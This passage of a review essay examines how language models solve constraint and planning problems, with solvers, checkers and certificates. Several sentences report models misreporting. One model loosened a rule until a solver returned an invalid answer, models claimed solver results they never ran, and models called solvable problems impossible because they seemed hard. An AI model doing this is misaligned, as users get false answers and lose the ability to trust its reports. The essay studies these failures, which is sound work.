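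*From Errors to Proofs* compared this with a repair prompt that reported only that the solver had found no solution. On the 14 problems that had no solution, DeepSeek-V3.2 invented one for 11 with the plain message and for 1 with the core. It had invented none when it answered without a solver, so the plain message had caused these errors. One problem required four mutually connected points to have different colours, with only three colours available. With the plain message, the model weakened its colouring rule until the solver returned an answer in which two connected points had the same colour. With the core, it judged that the rule matched the problem and left it unchanged.

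The core made no clear difference for Gemma 4, the stronger model. Across all 77 problems, Gemma was accurate on 88.3 per cent with the plain message and 89.6 per cent with the core, and never invented a solution with either. The evidence that cores work better than plain messages therefore comes from one model and 14 problems, though a difference of 11 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cores expose a mistranslation only if it leaves the program with no solution, as the false end of the day does. They don't expose the false end to Ben's busy time because the program still has solutions, so there is no conflict to extract. A dropped constraint also goes unnoticed if the program remains satisfiable, as does an added constraint that leaves at least one solution. The added constraint does no harm when any valid answer will do, but it can exclude the cheapest plan when the task is to minimise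 cost.

Other automatic checks can catch some of these errors. DRAGO, a system described by Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, searches for conflicting constraints and applies fixed rules, such as comparing the number of objects in the text with the number in the program. It keeps a rewrite of the program only if these checks then find fewer faults. On a benchmark of constraint problems, DRAGO raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 61.6 to 79.7 per cent, while letting the model review and rewrite its own program raised it to 69.8 per cent.

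Self-review did more harm elsewhere. Across four models and five benchmarks of logic, constraints and planning, it made 11.8 per cent of the correct translations wrong, compared with 1.3 per cent for DRAGO. On the logic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 found fault with every wrong translation but also with 90.6 per cent of the right ones, so their objections barely helped to tell the two apart. GPT-4 had done something similar with its colourings. Vaccarino and colleagues say that omitted constraints are still the main errors their own method misses, because a program that leaves one out may run without visible fault.

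Asking for more translations has limited benefit. On the constraint problems, the two Claude models got 39.2 per cent right with one translation each. Even with a perfect choice among three, they would have reached only 46.0 per cent, while DRAGO reached 59.9. Models tend to repeat their translation mistakes, so agreement between two attempts is weak evidence that either is right.

### One extra sentence

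If models fail mainly at translation, adding a single rule to a problem should cause errors. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on standard planning problems, such as rearranging blocks or finding a coin in a house. It added a one-sentence constraint to 100 problems of each kind, for example that any move of the red block must be followed immediately by a move of the yellow block. The models either wrote the plan directly or translated the problem into a formal language for a solver.

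The extra sentence often halved the share of correct plans, whether or not a solver did the planning. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the study, lost around 30 per cent. A harder search could explain the loss in direct planning, but it explains the loss less well in the translated problems, where the solver does the search and the rest of the text is unchanged.

Huang and colleagues found that, once they added a constraint, translation was no longer robust in two situations where it had previously seemed so, when problems had 50 blocks and when meaningless names replaced the usual ones. Accuracy fell by more than half for the better-performing DeepSeek models on the large problems, and by two-thirds or more on the renamed ones. The models may have relied partly on translations of the standard problems from their training data, which are less useful when a problem includes an unfamiliar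 rule.

A model could also understand a rule in English and still fail to write it in PDDL, the language most of the models used. PDDL describes each action by what must hold before it and what changes afterwards. It has no phrase for "immediately afterwards", so to express the rule about the yellow block, a model has to invent a marker showing that the red block has just moved, then change the other actions so that none of them can happen while the marker is on. A later version of PDDL has a section for constraints, but models did worse with it, mainly because they made more syntax errors.

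### Misreading and miswriting

The language in which a model writes its solver program seems to affect how many problems it solves. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 70.2 per cent of instances when it called OR-Tools from Python and 52.2 per cent when it used the same solver through MiniZinc. The problem descriptions were the same, so the model's understanding of the English probably does not explain the 18-point difference. *CP-SynC* (2026) found that syntax errors were the most common failure when models wrote MiniZinc. Those errors are at least visible, and the MiniZinc programs that returned an answer were right more often than the Python ones.

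The scheduling problems in *From Errors to Proofs* show even more clearly the difference between understanding a constraint and writing it for a solver. Gemma 4 solved all of them when it reasoned step by step in text. When it translated them for a solver, it solved none without repairs and only a third after repair with cores. The difficult part was writing rules about counts, such as the number of workers on a shift. Gemma must have understood those rules well enough to follow them, since it produced valid rosters in text.

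A high score for direct answers therefore limits how much misreading can matter. Gemma answered 98.7 per cent of the 77 problems correctly in text, so misread constraints can have spoiled at most 1.3 per cent of its answers. Its translations failed on 15.6 per cent of the problems before any repair, so counting faulty constraints in its programs would have greatly overstated how often it misread the problem. The same caution applies to the 12 combinations in which reasoning models did better without a solver, because their direct answers had fewer errors overall than their programs.

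Writing constraints formally can also reveal ones that a model would otherwise miss. In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found cases where a solver reached the right conclusion from the formal version, while a model reasoning on its own overlooked a constraint in it. It also found that models reported results from a solver they had never run, and that actually running the solver sometimes gave a different result.

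The evidence from solvers supports a narrower version of the capture view. Wrong constraints are a common cause of wrong answers even when the search is reliable, and some of these errors, such as dropping a rule or substituting a familiar problem for the stated one, look like misreadings. But a model's error rate when translating problems for a solver can't be used to estimate how often it misreads problems it solves in text.

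A simple experiment could separate misreadings from coding errors. The model would state each constraint in plain words before writing the code, and a researcher would compare both versions with the original. If a constraint is wrong in both versions, the model probably misread it, but if only the code is wrong, the model made the error while writing the code. The researcher could then give the model the same problem to solve in text. If its answers broke the constraints it had misread, the evidence linking translation errors to ordinary wrong answers would be much stronger.

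## Which answers can be trusted, and after what check

Someone who gets a timetable from a model mainly wants to know whether that timetable works. An outside check can often settle this, while average error rates and theories of why models fail can't. How much work the check takes depends on what the model has claimed. Confirming that an assignment works takes little, but confirming that no assignment exists can take a great deal. Confirming that a plan is the best possible means checking both that it works and that no better plan exists.

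### Checking an assignment

Heyman and Zylberberg's sample prompt gives a graph with eight vertices and 21 edges, and allows four colours. One valid colouring makes vertices 0, 2 and 4 green, 1 and 6 red, 3 blue, and 5 and 7 yellow. Confirming it takes 21 comparisons, one for each edge, plus a test that every vertex has one of the four allowed colours. That last test is easy to forget, but it's needed because models sometimes use values that don't exist, such as the bins they made up in *ConstraintBench*.

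Only 72 of the 65,536 possible colourings of this graph are valid. The check works the same way however the model arrived at its colouring, so a correct guess at the end of a muddled trace is as good as a correct colouring found by careful search. Each constraint needs one test, so a roster with 500 rules needs 500 tests, though some take more work than others.

A problem may have many solutions, so a check shouldn't compare the answer with just one stored solution. Pati and colleagues instead added the model's answer to the original problem as extra constraints and ran the solver again. If the enlarged problem still had a solution, the answer was valid.

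### Confirming that no assignment exists

If a model calls this graph impossible to colour, any one of the 72 valid colourings proves it wrong. If the graph really had an edge between 5 and 7, "impossible" would be right, but confirming it by brute force would mean testing all $4^8 = 65{,}536$ colourings. A computer can do that in a moment, but no computer could test all of the about $10^{60}$ colourings of a graph with 100 vertices.

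A certificate is evidence that a program can check without repeating the search. For the graph with the extra edge, vertices 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 are a certificate, because they all have edges to one another and so need five different colours. A program can confirm this by looking up the ten pairs in the edge list.

If a model invented the edge between 5 and 7 and gave those five vertices as its reason for answering "impossible", the same lookup would find no such edge, and the program would reject the argument. Heyman and Zylberberg's prompts asked only for the word "Impossible", which gives a program nothing to look up. Asking for a reason that a program can check could expose some of these errors, although a model might give a wrong reason for a right answer.

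A graph can be impossible to colour with four colours even if it has no five vertices that are all connected to each other. For example, a ring of five vertices needs three colours, and two more vertices joined to each other and to the whole ring need another two, which makes five. A general method has to handle any pattern of conflict, and SAT solvers do this by deriving new clauses from old ones until they reach a contradiction.

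A triangle with only two colours, red and blue, shows how such a proof works. Its vertices are 0, 1 and 2. Each edge gives two clauses: at least one end is red, and at least one end is blue.

1. Vertex 0 or 1 is red, and vertex 1 or 2 is blue. Vertex 1 can't be both colours, so either 0 is red or 2 is blue.
2. Vertex 0 or 2 is also red. Combining this with the previous line, 0 must be red.
3. The same argument with the colours swapped shows that 0 must be blue, which is a contradiction.

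Many SAT solvers can write out proofs of this kind for a separate program to check line by line. The checking program can be much simpler than the solver, and the user no longer has to trust that the solver has no bugs.

However, some proofs are too long to be practical, like the exponentially growing ones for Verma's expander formulas. The largest problems in *From Errors to Proofs* have 60 to 120 variables. At that size, the solver could quickly find and certify a solution, but it couldn't quickly certify that none existed, so the benchmark's largest problems all have solutions.

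An unsatisfiable core makes a proof of impossibility easier for a person to use. In the graph with the extra edge, the ten edges among the five vertices are a core. If those ten are real, the graph is uncolourable even if the model misread the other twelve. A person checking a colouring has to check every edge, because a mistake about any of them could hide a conflict. The core alone isn't a proof, since somebody still has to show that its constraints conflict.

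Models are unreliable at writing formal proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked them to prove theorems in a language that a program can check. On one problem, o3 left the proof empty and wrote that the problem was "too complex to resolve within given constraints". On another, GPT-5.2 wrongly answered that the theorem was invalid. The checker correctly rejected both responses. But a rejection shows only that the attempt failed, so the theorem may still be true.

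A long reasoning trace can't replace a certificate. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that treating such traces as a record of thinking gives users false confidence, because training rewards correct answers without guaranteeing that the steps before them are valid. A trace that ends "no other cases remain" is evidence of impossibility only if someone can check that the cases cover every possibility and that each one fails.

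### Confirming that an answer is the best one

To confirm that a solution is optimal, you need to check that it is valid and check a bound, which is a proof that no solution can do better. Suppose a model's answer is that the original 21-edge graph needs at least four colours and that four are enough. The colouring above shows that four are enough. Vertices 1, 2, 3 and 5 all have edges to one another, so they need four different colours. Checking the answer takes 21 comparisons for the colouring and six lookups for the bound.

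Bounds are often harder to find than this one. Proving that a £500 delivery route is the cheapest means proving that no valid route costs less, which is an impossibility claim with one added constraint, a cost below £500. Solvers often improve the best route found so far while also raising the bound, the lowest cost that might still be possible. If the solver stops with a £500 route and a bound of £480, the route may not be optimal, but it costs at most about 4 per cent more than the cheapest one, which is good enough for many purposes.

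A checker that tests only the constraints would miss many false claims of optimality. Tso and colleagues found that fewer than half of GPT-5.2-pro's valid plans were within 0.1 per cent of the optimum. The checker should also calculate the plan's cost, since models often reported it wrongly.

### How many answers of "impossible" are wrong

Heyman and Zylberberg's eight-vertex tests included 1,530 trials on colourable graphs and 970 on uncolourable ones for each model and wording. A model that called 10 per cent of the colourable graphs impossible and made no other mistakes would answer "impossible" wrongly 153 times and correctly 970 times. About 14 per cent of its 1,123 "impossible" answers would therefore be wrong.

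The 10 per cent figure is invented but plausible. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) reports error rates above 10 per cent for R1 and above 15 per cent for o1-mini on difficult types of problem.

A program that checks colourings would catch none of this model's errors. All 1,377 of its colourings are valid, and every error is among its 1,123 other answers, which contain no colouring to check. Real models also return some invalid colourings, which the program would catch. But on the larger graphs in these studies, the most common error was a false claim that no valid colouring exists, which a simple checker can't catch.

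The share of wrong answers also depends on how many of the problems have solutions. Let $s$ be the share of problems that are solvable, $f$ the share of solvable problems that the model calls impossible, and $t$ the share of infeasible problems that it correctly calls impossible. The share of its "impossible" answers that are wrong is then

$$w = \frac{s f}{s f + (1-s)\,t}.$$

In the illustration, 61 per cent of trials use solvable problems. In an office where 95 per cent of scheduling requests can be met, the same model would wrongly reject 95 of every 1,000 requests and rightly reject 50. About two-thirds of its "impossible" answers would be wrong, although the model is no worse than before.

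This happened with Grok 4.20 on the hard set of *MathConstraint*, where about 94 of its "impossible" answers were right and about 94 were wrong. The share of wrong ones would presumably be lower on easier problems.

### Recognising problems that can't be solved

A model's success at spotting infeasible problems means little unless we also know how often it rejects solvable ones. *BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on calendar problems with up to ten people and seven days. The models had to find a time when everyone was free, and sometimes also had to leave gaps around the meeting, avoid certain hours or choose the earliest slot that worked.

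o1-preview recognised about 70 per cent of the infeasible problems, while most of the models recognised fewer than 40 per cent. Butt and colleagues treat this as a significant improvement. But o1-preview was also among the models most likely to answer "no solution exists" when a solution did exist. On difficult problems it tended to give no solution, whereas other models offered a time that met some of the constraints. Part of its success on infeasible problems may therefore come from a greater readiness to say no.

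Later models seem to have a similar problem. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on preference problems, some of which had no valid answer. GPT-5.2 could solve the smaller problems and recognised most of the infeasible ones. On problems three times as large, which it could no longer solve, it declared infeasibility more often for harder types of problem. The study concludes that models declare a problem infeasible because it seems hard, not because they have established that it has no solution.

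Most models' accuracy on the infeasible problems fell sharply when the prompt no longer offered an explicit way to answer that there was no solution. A user who never mentions that a request might be impossible may therefore get more invented solutions, though these are easy to catch.

As problems grow, models can also wrongly report that a solution exists. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) tested models on unsatisfiable formulas with few clauses relative to their number of variables. Formulas with so few clauses normally have solutions. Accuracy fell sharply from 25 variables upwards. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than general-purpose models, some of which almost always answered "satisfiable", but their accuracy also fell.

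The practical remedy is to run a solver whenever a model answers "impossible". The solver may find an assignment that meets the constraints, which shows the model was wrong, or prove that none exists. If it runs out of time, the model's answer should count as a guess.

### o1 and R1 with an outside checker

The most direct test of pairing o1 with a checker comes from planning, where a program can check a plan by carrying out its moves one at a time. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) evaluated o1-preview and o1-mini on planning and scheduling benchmarks and ran similar tests on R1. The table gives the percentage of Blocksworld problems solved in one attempt, using figures from the project page *LLMs and Planning*.

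| Problem | o1-preview | o1-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 97.8 | 56.6 | 99.1 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 52.8 | 19.1 | 43.3 |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | 37.3 | 3.5 | 25.8 |
| Blocksworld Hard | 23.65 | 10 | 53.6 |

The randomised version of Mystery Blocksworld uses random names instead of misleading words. Neither version is harder than the original for a planning program. o1-preview and R1 solved nearly all the original problems but well under half of the randomised ones. R1's success rate was lower than o1-preview's on both renamed sets but more than twice as high on the hard set of 110 PDDL problems.

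On an existing set of calendar problems, o1-preview did so well that Butt and colleagues considered the set saturated. Most of the problems in it involved only two people and one day. A model can master those and still struggle with larger meetings, so these results are compatible with the failures on the harder calendar problems in *BENCHAGENTS*.

The paired system has o1 propose plans until a sound checker accepts one, as in the earlier experiments with GPT-4. Valmeekam and colleagues found that this pairing further improved o1's performance, contrary to OpenAI's advice.

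By a rough calculation, o1-preview would solve about 93 per cent of hard Blocksworld problems within ten attempts each if every attempt had an independent 23.65 per cent chance of success. With no limit on attempts, it would need a little over four per problem on average, and R1 would need fewer than two. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true gain from retrying would be smaller.

Each retry requires another call to a slow, expensive model. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that o1's costs were high and unpredictable even without retries. In a case study, they found that other ways of using extra computation did just as well for the same price. For a buyer with a sound checker, the relevant figure is the cost per accepted answer, which may be lower for a cheaper model that fails more often.

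Retrying is most wasteful when no solution exists. The checker will reject every plan, and o1 will use up all its attempts without showing whether the problem is unsolvable or just hard.

### The case for certified answers

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a program should check every answer before it reaches a user. Their argument applies when people can state the hard constraints, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and a violation would have serious consequences. In their proposed system, a neural network suggests an answer, and a checker tests it and sends details of any violation back to the network. If the network hasn't produced a valid answer after a fixed number of attempts, a complete solver takes over.

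Their main reason is that accuracy describes a set of answers, while a user has only one. Even if a model is right 99.9 per cent of the time, today's roster could be one of the exceptions. The user can find out by checking the roster, but not from the model's confidence. This argument would still hold if models became much better.

Kong and colleagues' evidence on error rates is less convincing for reasoning models because it comes mainly from networks built for sudoku. One such network, AKOrN, solved 89.5 per cent of puzzles with fewer starting digits than those in its training, even after 4,096 attempts per puzzle. Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural system would refute their position if it had a violation rate below 1 per cent on a test registered in advance and unlike its training data. Reasoning models can already be that accurate on small problems. At high effort, o3-mini made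 only two errors in 5,000 trials on eight-vertex graphs. Those trials don't meet all of the paper's conditions, but they suggest that the result of such a test would depend heavily on the size of the problems. The paper's argument about individual answers doesn't depend on any particular error rate.

Sudoku is also an odd case for combining a network with a solver. In the paper, the network takes about 10 milliseconds to suggest an answer, while a solver finishes the hardest puzzles in about 42 microseconds. A user who already has the puzzle as digits would do better to use the solver alone. The network is more useful when the input is a photograph or a paragraph of text, or when a solver would take too long.

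In reply to the suggestion that models can call a solver themselves, Kong and colleagues point out that models sometimes answer without calling it, translate the problem wrongly, or ignore its result. A compulsory final check catches invalid answers that come from skipping the solver or ignoring its result. It doesn't catch those caused by a wrong translation if the checker uses that same translation.

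When a model translates a problem for a sound checker, the guarantee covers only $C'$, the constraints as the model wrote them. This is the main limit of the proposal. Kong and colleagues say that their guarantee still holds in this case, and cite a system that proved 95.08 per cent of a set of theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language. But the benchmark's theorems were already written in Lean, so the result doesn't test whether a model can translate a request faithfully.

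The checker should therefore be built from the original constraints, independently of the model's answer. For a timetable, the rooms, working hours and bookings may already be in a database, and ordinary code can test the answer against them. If the request exists only as text, a person has to check that the formal constraints match it.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much a person has to review. A language model turns a written policy into a formal specification in Lean. It then writes checkers, along with proofs that each checker matches its rule in the specification. A program checks the proofs, so a person needs to read only the specification. While another model works on a task, the system extracts that model's intermediate decisions and interrupts it if they break a rule. With such checkers, Qwen3-30B completed 87 per cent of a set of telephone-company support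 tasks, up from 32 per cent.

Two weak points remain. The system often relies on a language model to extract the decisions from the trace, and the checker can't correctly judge a decision that the language model extracted wrongly. Also, when the model being checked fails to correct itself after five attempts, the system returns "No solution". This safely withholds a bad answer, but it doesn't prove that the problem has no solution, and a user could easily think it does.

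Many real tasks also have constraints that nobody has written down. A head teacher may know that two colleagues shouldn't share an office, or that a class is unmanageable on Friday afternoons. Kong and colleagues recommend checking whatever rules people can state and having a model estimate the rest. Their example is drug discovery, where a program can enforce the rules of chemical bonding while a neural network estimates toxicity. They call the result partial certification, which is better than none as long as users know which part wasn't checked.

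A timetable that satisfies every stated rule may turn out to be useless once somebody mentions an unwritten one, such as a rule about Fridays. A proof that no solution exists still holds when rules are added, because extra constraints can't create a solution. But people are often willing to relax a stated rule once they see its consequences, and the proof may not hold for the relaxed problem.

The table lists the checks for each type of answer, assuming that the checker uses the original constraints.

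| Answer | Necessary check | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| An assignment | Test every constraint and confirm that every value is allowed | Whether a better assignment exists, and whether this one breaks an unwritten rule |
| "Impossible" | Check a proof of infeasibility or rule out every assignment | Whether people would relax one of the stated rules |
| "Optimal" | Test the assignment, recalculate its value and check a bound that matches it | Whether the stated goal is what people want, and whether the plan breaks an unwritten rule |
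| "No answer found" | None, because the answer makes no claim about the problem | Whether a solution exists |
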